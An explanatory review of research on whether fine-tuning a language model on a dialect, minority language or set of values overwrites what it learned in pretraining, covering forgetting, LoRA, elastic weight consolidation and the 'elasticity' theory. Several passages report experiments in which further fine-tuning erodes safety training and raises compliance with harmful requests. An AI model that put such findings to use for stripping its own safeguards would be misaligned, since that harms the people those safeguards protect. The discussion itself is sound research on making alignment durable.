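# Whether Fine-Tuning on a Minority Dialect, Language or Set of Values Overwrites What a Language Model Learned First

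## What can persist when a language model is trained further

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It gains most of its abilities from a long first round of training on web pages, books and code, and most of that text is in a few standard languages, especially English. Developers who want a model for a regional dialect, a minority language or a community with different values usually train an existing model further on a much smaller collection of text instead of starting from scratch. Researchers disagree about what happens to the patterns the model learned first, partly because they measure different things and call them by the same name.

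Québec French differs from the French of France in spelling conventions, idioms and borrowings from English, and it makes up little of the French text that models train on. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, collected 86.6 million tokens of it from books, Wikipedia, a newspaper, forums and online comments. They trained three existing models on this corpus for six passes, with no text from earlier training mixed in, then tested them on four Québec French tasks and four general French ones, each scored out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), gained 1.7 points on the Québec tasks and 13.0 on general French. Llama-3.2-1B gained 1.2 points on the Québec tasks but lost 8.0 on general French. CroissantLLM, which is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-1B but was built for French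 and English from the start, gained 4.5 points on the Québec tasks and 3.5 on general French.

Training on the same text considerably weakened one model's general French and seems to have improved another's. Some of the larger Llama's gain may come from learning to answer the test at all, because it started from 34.4 on a film-review task where giving every review the same label scores about 34. All three models also got worse at yes/no reading comprehension, a loss that the averages hide and that Khan and colleagues attribute to the lack of question-and-answer text in their corpus. The scores show that Llama-3.1-8B can still classify standard French sentences. They don't show whether it would answer a user in Montréal in the French of Montréal or of Paris, because none of the eight tasks has the model write anything.

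### The stages of training

**Pretraining** comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict each next token in a huge corpus by adjusting its weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that another open family was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion that include long documents.

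The dominant variety is the language, standard or outlook with by far the most text in this stage, such as US English or Modern Standard Arabic. A low-resource variety has little text available for training, though how little varies widely. Within the Turkic family, *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky, 2026) places Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek in a moderate group, Turkmen below them, and Gagauz lowest, with almost no digital text.

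**Continued pretraining**, which the Québec models had, extends the original next-token training to new raw text. Khan and colleagues list earlier projects that used 0.34 billion tokens for Galician, 4.2 billion for Basque, 45 billion for Kazakh, 400 billion for Hindi and 600 billion or more for Arabic. Two papers that both report "continued pretraining" may differ in the amount of training text by a factor of more than a thousand.

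**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. **Preference optimisation** usually follows, and makes the model more likely to give answers that the training data or a reward signal marks as better than others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, while PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that score answers the model has just produced. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. Xu and colleagues used 3.7 million text conversations (and a much larger quantity of image data) for SFT, then 245,898 preference pairs before a final length filter. Finally, they used 8,354 prompts to align the smaller model with a written charter of values.

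Later training stages use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining and 45 billion in all the stages from SFT onwards, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The Québec corpus has one token for every 170,000 in a pretraining run the size of Apertus's. The claim of elasticity, that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards its pretraining distribution when it trains further, starts from this imbalance. But the small dataset comes last, and ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit the current text, so we can't tell from token counts alone which effect is stronger.

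Any of the later stages can change all the weights or only a few. The commonest way to change few is **LoRA**, low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), with r much smaller than d or k, so that the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, as in the Québec experiment, the method trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. The paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers on GPT-3. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, developers can permanently add BA to W.

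LoRA never changes the original weights W, so anyone who keeps B and A separate can remove them and recover the old model exactly. But the adapted model can still behave very differently, because it uses W + BA, and a small change to a matrix can change a great deal of behaviour.

### Three meanings of persistence

The claim that the standard "persists" in a dialect model can mean three things. The first is that the old ability survives, as when a Québec model can still parse a Parisian newspaper. This is called retention, and nearly everyone wants it. The second is that the model still produces the old default, which is its output when the prompt does not specify a variety or a stance. If a user writes in dialect and the model replies in the standard, the adaptation has failed at its purpose. The third is that the weights still store the old pattern although the model no longer shows it.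 Researchers call it spurious forgetting when performance has dropped but the knowledge can still be recovered.

These come apart in every combination.

| State of an old skill in the standard | Default is still the standard | Default is now the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Works on request | The model writes dialect only when told to | The model writes the dialect and has lost nothing |
| Fails on request, but is still stored | Replies come in the standard; the skill fails until a new prompt or brief retraining restores it | Replies come in dialect even when the user asks for the standard; brief retraining brings it back |
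| Gone | Replies come in a poorer standard, and the skill takes as long to relearn as it took to learn | The model writes only dialect and would have to learn the standard afresh |

Apertus 1.5 lost little of what the previous version could do. Xu and colleagues added 5,000 translation examples for each of the six written varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. Bilingual raters, who did not know which model had produced which text, scored translations from German into Sursilvan, the largest variety, at 77.1 out of 100, compared with 51.8 for the previous version. The score for German into English also rose, from 86.9 to 92.5. Scores fell in some other directions, including by six points for English into Hindi. The two versions also differ in trillions of tokens of other training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Romansh examples.

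A skill can also fail on request while its ingredients are plainly still there. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 117,000 sentence pairs, each with English on one side. Before this training, when the prompt called for a translation between two of the other languages, say German into Czech, the output was in the requested language 85.1 per cent of the time. Afterwards it was 22.1 per cent. Yet in the directions it had trained on, which include English into Czech, the model chose the right language 96.7 per cent of the time, so it had hardly forgotten how to write Czech. It had learned that German input goes with English output. When Liu and Niehues repeated the training with instructions written in the target language, the figure was 82.0 per cent. (That was a new training run with different instructions,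 so it shows how to avoid the loss and leaves open whether the damaged model could have recovered.)

The Apertus results probably contain another instance. Between versions, the smaller model's score for translating English into Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2, while its score for Croatian, a very close relative written in Latin letters, stayed at 58. The metric counts shared strings of characters, so a model that started writing Serbian in the Latin alphabet would score close to zero. It is more likely that the model switched alphabets than that it lost Serbian but kept Croatian.

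### Catastrophic forgetting and two ways to limit it

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of performance on earlier material caused by training on new material. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on a second task changes the weights that mattered for the first, and nothing in the second task's objective preserves them.

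The simplest remedy is **replay**, which means mixing some of the earlier kind of data into the new training data so that the weights are fitted to both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought it impractical for long sequences of tasks, because the store of old examples grows with every task. This is less of a problem for a developer with one old corpus and one new one, and replay is now routine. Xu and colleagues found that after SFT on sequences of at most 16,384 tokens, their smaller model's score for retrieving facts from very long inputs had dropped from 54.8 to 8.3, while short inputs were unaffected. They then added a training stage that combined long documents and synthetic long-input tasks from the earlier training with some of the ordinary SFT data.

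**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC), Kirkpatrick and colleagues' own proposal, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty to the loss L_B for the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ_i is the current value of weight i and θ*_i is its value when the old training ended, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from its old value. F_i measures how much the old task depends on that weight. The sum runs over all weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old position, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more. If one weight has F = 10 and another has F = 0.1, moving the first adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

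F_i comes from the Fisher information matrix. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), which covers a quite different kind of model, defines it as the squared gradient of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to weight i, averaged over the data. A large value means that a small change to the weight alters the model's predictions a lot. The average need not cover much data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 samples were enough for a stable estimate on a set of small photographs.

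Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a fixed way. Ordinary training on a second shuffle ruined the network's performance on the first. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved much of that performance, but the network could not learn the second task properly. It learned both tasks with EWC, which penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the first task. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task probably lies near the old one.

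### Why dialects and values are harder to judge

Unlike an unrelated language, a dialect shares most of its words and grammar with its standard, so training on the dialect is partly training on the standard too. About 60 per cent of the Québec corpus is formal prose from books, Wikipedia and a newspaper. This prose in effect provides some replay, though Khan and colleagues did not set out to include any, and it may be one reason why two of their models lost so little. The overlap could also make EWC harder to use. In the digit experiments, similar tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. It is far from certain that this carries over to varieties of one language, but if it does, EWC would most strongly resist changes to the weights that the dialect needs to change.

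Scores can also be misleading. In one of the Québec tasks, the model judges whether sentences are grammatical by the official norm, and the ungrammatical ones contain mistakes that are common in Québec. Forum posts, comments and transcribed speech make up the other 40 per cent of the training corpus, and much of this text contains the same kinds of mistakes. Khan and colleagues suspect that their models learned to accept them. A model can therefore lose points for learning the dialect as people write it. Many dialects also have no fixed spelling, so a metric that compares strings can penalise a good answer for how it is spelled.

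Romansh is a useful check on these generalisations. Its regional varieties each have their own spelling and literary tradition (*Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, 2026), and speakers of one often have trouble understanding another (*RUMLEM*, 2026). Because the spellings are fixed, researchers can count how often a model writes in the wrong variety. *Translation Asymmetry* found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often did so when translating from German, whereas a smaller translation model fine-tuned for the purpose kept to the right variety. A minority language can also have a dominant variety of its own. *ALEE* (2026), a test of embedding models (which turn text into vectors), found the best results for Rumantsch Grischun, the constructed common standard, while results for the other varieties tended to get worse as the number of speakers fell.

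Values have no equivalent of a grammar book, even a disputed one. A Sursilvan speaker can say that a translation is wrong, but nobody has similar authority over how much a grown child owes a parent. Developers typically use a survey of what some population thinks as the standard, or a document they have written themselves, such as the Apertus charter. In the final stage of training, a second model compared each answer with the charter and wrote feedback, and training moved the smaller Apertus model towards the answer it would have given with that feedback in view. Its charter score rose from 56.8 to 66.7. The previous stage, in which answers were judged only on helpfulness, had already raised the score from 34.3 to 56.8. The charter may mostly ask for good answers, or the scoring may reward good answers whatever their values; both explanations fit the figures. For values too, it is unclear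 what a model should retain. Most people would want it to keep refusing to help build weapons after further training, but they would disagree about nearly everything else.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky, who report no experiments, argue that LoRA partly protects old abilities because it confines the change to a small subspace of the weights. Liu and Niehues tested LoRA on translation and found about as much forgetting as with full fine-tuning. They note that Biderman and colleagues found a protective effect for code and mathematics in 2024, and they suspect the results differ because translation requires a smaller change to the model. The subspace argument could not have predicted this difference, because it is based only on how LoRA works and does not take the task into account.

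Researchers can control the order and amount of all of a model's training data only if they train it from scratch. This makes training from scratch the natural way to test entrenchment, the hypothesis that early learning becomes harder to change as training goes on. However, the models trained for such tests are usually small, and larger models may behave differently.

The main evidence on retention comes from experiments that compare a real model before and after fine-tuning. What these comparisons can show depends on what else changed in between. Liu and Niehues drew 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair from the same source and found that forgetting increased with the amount of data, so they can attribute the difference to that amount. Two released versions of a model may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

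In a recovery test, researchers try to restore a behavior that a model no longer shows, using a different prompt or a little retraining. If a prompt alone restores the behavior, that is strong evidence that the model still stored it. If retraining restores it, the result needs to be compared with a control model that never had the behavior, because the retraining may have taught it from scratch. A failed test is weaker evidence that the behavior is gone, since another prompt might have worked.

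Researchers study hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, often with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict, for example, whether a sentence is in dialect. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers must also alter the numbers and observe the output.

Surveys and audits record how finished models answer questions, so they are the best evidence of models' default behavior. They are weak evidence of what causes that behavior, because without the checkpoint from before the extra training, nobody can tell whether that training introduced a pattern or failed to remove it.

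## The argument that models revert to their larger dataset

A pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens is 10,000 times the size of a dialect corpus of 100 million. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that an imbalance like this makes fine-tuning shallow and easy to undo. Formally, they call a model elastic if some simple procedure, using far less data than the fine-tuning did, can bring it close to its state before fine-tuning. They divide elasticity into two tendencies. **Resistance** is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution of outputs. **Rebound** is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back towards that distribution when it trains on something else, and to do so faster the more fine-tuning it has had.

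Ji and colleagues write about safety training, but their central theorem concerns only a larger dataset and a smaller one, so if it holds, it should also apply to fine-tuning on a dialect. The paper won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Prediction as compression

The argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total over a text is its compressed length and, apart from the choice of unit, the loss that pretraining minimises, so text that the model fits badly also compresses badly.

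Ji and colleagues simplify text to strings of 0s and 1s and arrange all the responses in a dataset as a **token tree**. Each branch adds a 0 or a 1, and each node's weight is the share of responses that begin with the string leading to it. If 30 per cent of responses start with 1, and a third of those continue with 0, the node for 1 weighs 0.3 and the node for 10 weighs 0.1. The researchers treat training as learning these weights. Because a finite model can't learn the whole tree, they cut it off at a certain depth, which they assume is greater for larger models, and give the shortest codes to the most likely remaining responses.

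A model trained on several datasets learns a single tree whose weights are averages over the datasets, in proportion to their sizes. Suppose half the responses in the dialect corpus begin with a phrase that never occurs in the trillion tokens of pretraining text. A model of the dialect alone would encode the phrase in one bit. In the combined tree, the phrase's weight falls from 1/2 to about 1/20,000, and encoding it takes 14.3 bits.

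To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues calculate a **normalised compression rate** for each one by subtracting its average code length γ from log M, where M is the number of responses in the cut tree. A code that treated every response as equally likely would have an average length of log M, so the rate measures how much shorter the model's code is because it accounts for which responses are common.

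### The theorem, with numbers

Theorem 3.2 concerns a large dataset D₁, a smaller one D₂, and a perturbation D₃ that is smaller still. Write k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. When k is very large and l very small, the normalised rates γ₁ and γ₂ for the large and small datasets satisfy

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "of the same order as" and leaves a constant factor open. In words, adding a little of D₃ changes the fit to the smaller dataset about k times as fast as the fit to the larger one.

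For a trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 million tokens of dialect, k is 10,000. If D₃ is a million tokens of other text, such as customer-service transcripts in the standard language, l is 0.01. The theorem then predicts that the fit to the dialect will change about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

That is a ratio, though, and both changes are tiny. With these sizes, the published proof gives a change of at most about 0.000001 for the dialect and 0.0000000001 for the pretraining text, on a scale where doubling the probability of a response counts as 0.7. The theorem doesn't cover a perturbation as large as the dialect corpus itself. It also doesn't predict whether the model will answer a dialect speaker in dialect, because it averages over all responses and doesn't account for the prompt.

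Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end, with stiffness representing dataset size and extension representing the change in fit. The same force stretches both springs, so each extends in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one is 10,000 times as stiff as the other and stretches by a millimetre, the other stretches by ten metres. The comparison conveys the inverse proportion well, but it can mislead because a stretched spring pulls back by itself, while a fine-tuned model doesn't change until somebody trains it again.

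### Which way the fit moves

The factor k is better supported than the direction of the change. In the published theorem, both derivatives are positive. A higher normalised rate means a better fit under the paper's own formula, so the perturbation would improve the fit to both datasets. In the accompanying text, however, a lower rate is better, so both fits would get worse. In the version on Peking University's project page, the formula is γ − log M, k has a minus sign in front of it, and the fit to the pretraining data improves while the fit to the fine-tuning data gets worse.

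Only the project page's version of the argument describes reversion, and it must also assume that the fine-tuning data and the perturbation each resemble some part of the pretraining data. Without this assumption, a direct calculation gives the opposite result. Let X be the weight of a response relative to the average, and suppose the three datasets are independent of each other. For large k, the average log-probability of the smaller dataset changes at the rate (E[1/X] − 1)/k, and that of the larger one at −(E[1/X] − 1)/k². E[1/X] exceeds 1 whenever the weights vary, so the smaller dataset becomes more probable. Unrelated text spreads the model's probability more evenly, and some of it moves to responses that the large dataset had made very unlikely.

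The extra assumption is reasonable for many dialects, because a web-scale corpus usually contains some dialect text and a great deal of text in the standard language. Fine-tuning on the dialect then shifts the mixture toward the dialect, and later training on the standard language shifts it back.

### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on each of three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (questions and answers labelled for safety). They saved the model after each third of the data. They then had the saved versions answer new prompts and trained them on one another's answers, both backwards (a later version on an earlier one's answers) and forwards (an earlier version on a later one's).

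Training backwards gave a lower training loss than training forwards in all 27 comparisons. Sometimes the loss was much lower. For Llama3-8B on Alpaca, between the second and third versions, it was 0.2268 backwards and 0.3229 forwards. Sometimes the two were almost the same, as with Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, where the loss was 0.1719 backwards and 0.1721 forwards.

The result is consistent, but it is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The comparison used only versions that had already had some fine-tuning, not the pretrained model itself. A later version has passed through the earlier one's state, which may be enough to make the earlier one's answers easier for it to learn. The two directions of training also use different target texts. If models give more varied answers as fine-tuning goes on, the later answers are harder for any model to predict.

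The rebound experiments bear more directly on the claim. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B to continue film reviews favourably, using 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive reviews, and then trained them on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They used a separate classifier to score how many continuations were positive. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. Most of the drop came early, and then the scores levelled off. A parallel experiment with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep drop as rebound and the levelling off as resistance to moving further once the model is close to its pretrained distribution. But a score that starts high can also fall further, and any falling score levels off as it nears its minimum.

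The pattern grew stronger with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model, when DPO replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage, and when negative training came first.

Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining by using versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and then earlier versions saved after 0.1 to 1.0 trillion. Those with more pretraining dropped faster at first. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the theorem directly, because k rises with the size of the pretraining set while the fine-tuning stays the same. But the test can't separate the amount of text from the length of training. If early learning hardens as training goes on, an idea called entrenchment, we would also expect later versions to keep their earlier behavior.

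### Data all at once and data in order

The theorem describes a model fitted to D₁, D₂ and D₃ together, so the model would come out the same whether it saw the dialect before or after the trillion tokens. Real training is sequential, and the latest data have far more influence than their size would suggest. In Liu and Niehues's translation experiment, a dataset that was tiny compared with the model's pretraining data was enough to make it usually produce the wrong language in directions they had not trained. A model fitted to all the data at once would hardly have changed. Models trained on one language and then another also often forget the first, which would not happen if they were fitted to both together.

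The rebound experiments have the same difficulty. A few hundred film reviews visibly changed what the models wrote, but the theorem allows a change of only a tiny fraction of a per cent when the new data is that small compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining. So most of the drop came from something the theorem leaves out.

Replay brings real training closer to the theorem's setting, because the model then trains on old and new data together. But matching the theorem's proportions for the 100 million dialect tokens would require replaying the entire trillion. In practice the new data gets a much larger share. The relevant k is the ratio in the mixture that the model actually trains on, which may be nearer to 1 than to 10,000. Still, *Alignment Pretraining* found that the effects of pretraining on text about AI outlast later training, and something similar could be true of a dominant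 dialect, though the theorem would not explain it.

The theorem also assumes that the weights of responses in different datasets are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work. For dialects, that assumption is probably the lesser problem, because the factor k appears in the calculation above whatever the distribution. Independence is harder to defend, because a dialect overlaps so heavily with its standard that a phrase common in one is usually common in the other. Further training on the standard would therefore help to maintain much of the dialect, and the features at risk would be those that the standard lacks or contradicts.

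Sentiment and safety also differ from dialect in that they have opposites. After training a model to write favourable reviews, an experimenter can train it on hostile ones. A dialect such as Québécois has no opposite to train on, and a model fine-tuned on it would more realistically lose it through further training on ordinary text in the standard variety. A test of reversion would train a dialect model on unrelated standard text and measure whether its default returned to the standard. Ji and colleagues' experiments used opposing data, which would push a model away from its fine-tuning even if it had no tendency to revert to its pretraining.

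### Rebound without the pretraining corpus

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a kind of rebound from sequential training. In supervised fine-tuning, each update raises the probability of the tokens in the training data and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts. Huang and colleagues ask how such an update affects the chance of an "aligned" response, which can mean a safe answer or a favourable review, depending on the experiment. The training data contribute a **driving force** and the model's own predictions contribute a **rebound force**. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

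−π⁺ Σ(π̃ᵢ⁺)² + π⁻ Σ(π̃ᵢ⁻)².

Here π⁺ is the probability that the response is aligned, and π̃ᵢ⁺ is the probability that token i comes next given an aligned response; π⁻ and π̃ᵢ⁻ are the corresponding probabilities for responses that are not aligned. The sum of squares measures narrowness, and equals 1 if aligned responses always continue with the same token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens. A model that has learned one stock answer is therefore pushed away from it harder than a model that has learned many. The formula does not include the size of the pretraining corpus.

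They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using 8,192 examples per stage in most experiments. When they trained the models in one direction and then the other, the models quickly returned to their starting level. Models first trained to give bad advice also returned after only a few steps of training on good advice. These results replicate those of Ji and colleagues. But the models returned quickly however long the first stage had lasted, which seems to conflict with the claim that models revert faster after deeper fine-tuning.

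Another experiment kept the prompts fixed and varied the safe answers. One set used a single refusal for every prompt, the second used ten different refusals, the third used full answers, and the fourth used the same full answers rewritten in ten styles. Safety started at the same level but declined faster with narrower sets, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. One-line refusals contain fewer tokens than full answers, so dataset size may explain part of this, but it can hardly explain the difference between the plain and restyled answers. If the result carries over to dialects, training on a corpus from a single newspaper would have a less lasting effect than training on an equally large corpus that also included letters, radio and novels.

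Huang and colleagues also checked whether a model whose behaviour had returned to its starting level had fully returned to its original state. They trained Gemma-2-2B on positive reviews, then on negative ones until the share of positive output matched the original, and measured the average log-probability of the positive reviews. It was −3.000 before training and, after both stages, −2.893 when the first stage had lasted 128 steps or −2.874 when it had lasted 1,024. A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain why these values differ from the original. Most of the difference may arise because the negative reviews are also film reviews, so training on them would teach the model to predict film reviews in general. The length of the first stage had a larger effect in the safety data (−1.152 and −1.041), and in every setting the models relearned the first-stage behaviour faster if they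 had initially trained on it for longer.

Huang and colleagues present these results as consistent with their theory, since nobody can measure the two forces directly in a model of this size. The theory covers fine-tuning on limited data, not pretraining. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites two other explanations for fragile safety training. Some work locates safety in a very small number of neurons, layers and directions, and one study attributes the fragility to aggressive optimisation settings. Either could operate alongside elasticity. If optimisation settings matter much, though, two developers with identical corpora could get quite different amounts of reversion, and the ratio of dataset sizes would not predict the difference.

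### Choosing training examples by their gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, apply elasticity to the choice of training examples. An example's gradient shows how the weights would have to change to fit it better, and a larger gradient means a larger change. Bach and colleagues suspected that examples with large gradients do most to move a model back towards its pretrained state. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions with answers, using either the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients nearest the median, or a random set. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model's output distribution was from that of the pretrained model and that of the safety-trained model.

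| Model | Examples chosen | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

These figures are better evidence of reversion than a falling safety score, because they measure closeness to the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data were not chosen to oppose the earlier training. Part of the pattern must come from larger gradients moving the model further, but a move in an arbitrary direction would not be expected to bring it closer to the pretrained model.

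Bach and colleagues also compared the direction of the gradients with the direction from the safety-trained weights to the pretrained ones. They found modest correlations with gradient size in some parts of the last layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers. Even the modest correlations are hard to interpret because training moves the weights against the gradient, so by the paper's definitions a gradient that points towards the pretrained weights would push the model away from them.

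Selecting examples this way reduced compliance with harmful requests. Over a sequence of four ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5 complied with an average of 36.7 per cent of harmful test requests after standard fine-tuning. The average was 10.2 per cent when Bach and colleagues trained it only on examples near the median, and 17.4 per cent when they used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights. For LLaMA-3.1, the corresponding figures were 44.2, 18.3 and 40.2 per cent.

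The examples with the largest gradients had little to do with safety. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, against 201.7 for those with the smallest gradients, and many were classification tasks or questions with a short factual answer. The safety-trained model tended to write at length, so training on these examples may first undo that habit, with safety declining as a side effect. The same filter could be a poor choice for a dialect, because the sentences that differ most from the standard language are likely to have some of the largest gradients. Dropping them could remove the material that the model most needs to learn.

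## Models trained from scratch on one language and then another

In their TinyLlama experiment, Ji and colleagues could not separate **entrenchment**, in which early learning becomes harder to change as training continues, from the effect of more text. Researchers who train small models from scratch can separate them, because they choose when to introduce the second language and how much text in that language to use.

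### The critical period in people

The idea of training a model on one language and then another comes from research on how people learn languages. Adults who take up a second language usually end up with a weaker grasp of its grammar and accent than people who grew up with it. They also rarely forget their first language, even if they emigrate and stop using it, whereas young children can forget theirs. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Korean-born people whom French families had adopted. They no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. Linguists call the years before a new language becomes harder to master and the first becomes harder to forget the critical period.

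One explanation is that the brain loses plasticity, its capacity to rewire, as it matures. The other is that learning uses up plasticity. Ellis and Lambon Ralph argued in 2000 that the units of an untrained network have middling activations, which allow large weight changes. Training pushes the activations towards extremes, where the weights barely change even if the network makes large errors. In a sigmoid unit with activation a, for example, the weight change is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.01 when a is 0.99, so the same error changes the weights about 1/25 as much in the second case.

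If language models become entrenched in their first language, a model should learn a second language less well when training on it starts late, and should retain the first language if it was trained on it for long. A model fine-tuned on a dialect would then learn the dialect slowly, with little risk of losing the standard language.

### Five training schedules

Constantinescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models (137 million parameters), which predict the next token, and RoBERTa models (125 million), which fill in hidden tokens. They paired English with German, a related language, and with Finnish, an unrelated one. Each language had 600 million tokens from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, and in the main experiments each training stage consisted of six passes over its data.

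| Schedule | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | One language | More text in the same language |
| Interleaved | Both languages in alternation | None |
| Sequential | First language | Second language only |
| Sequential-interleaved | First language | Both languages in alternation |
| Sequential with EWC | First language | Second language, with a penalty on changing weights that matter to the first |

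The researchers tested the models only in English, so they trained them on English second to study learning and first to study forgetting. They measured how well each model predicted English text and how well it did on comprehension tasks after fine-tuning. They also used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", to test whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

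Models that learned English second did as well as models trained on both languages interleaved, or slightly better, whereas people tend to do worse in a language they learn later. Under both schedules, GPT-2 preferred the grammatical sentence about 75 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people agree with the answer key 89 per cent of the time. The monolingual models did best, but they had seen twice as much English.

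The sequential models trained on English first lost it quickly once training on the second language began. Measured by their predictions of English text, they had forgotten almost everything by the end. Their scores on the comprehension tasks fell less, probably because fine-tuning for those tasks gives the model some English again, so it is unclear how much English was still stored. Keeping English in the training data during the second stage prevented the loss completely.

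Entrenchment should grow with training, so Constantinescu and colleagues also trained models for 48 passes per language, with one run per condition. The sequential and interleaved models ended up about equally good at English, and the sequential ones still lost much of their German or Finnish.

Only models trained with EWC, which deliberately reduces plasticity, showed both effects seen in people. They kept part of their first language and learned the second much less well. A penalty strong enough to keep the first language at its original level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5 nats. If this is a loss per token, the probability assigned to the correct token fell by a factor of about 4.5 on average. For any given penalty, performance on the second language eventually stopped improving with more training.

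The comparison favours the sequential models in one respect, because they were tested on English straight after a stage of training only on English, during which they lost their other language. The sequential-interleaved schedule removes that advantage. Under it, GPT-2 learned English worse than under the sequential schedule, but RoBERTa learned it better.

Another difficulty is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Constantinescu and colleagues lowered it during each stage, as is usual, but raised it again for the second language. They acknowledge that this may have restored some plasticity. That is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about people, who get no such restart. It matters less for dialect models, because developers normally restart the learning rate for fine-tuning too.

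Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that older networks became entrenched because they were too small, while modern ones have spare capacity. The activation function may also matter. GPT-2 uses one called GELU, which has no upper limit, so strongly active units keep responding to errors.

### The same test on speech

Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, repeated the test with HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled audio. They used recordings of adults talking to small children, with 106.5 hours per language for the English-Japanese pair and 81.6 for the English-French pair. They saved ten versions of each model at points between 5,000 and 120,000 training steps in the first language, then trained each version for 120,000 steps on the second language, either alone or mixed with the first. They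 then checked whether the model represented one speaker's "dig" as closer to another speaker's "dig" than to "dog".

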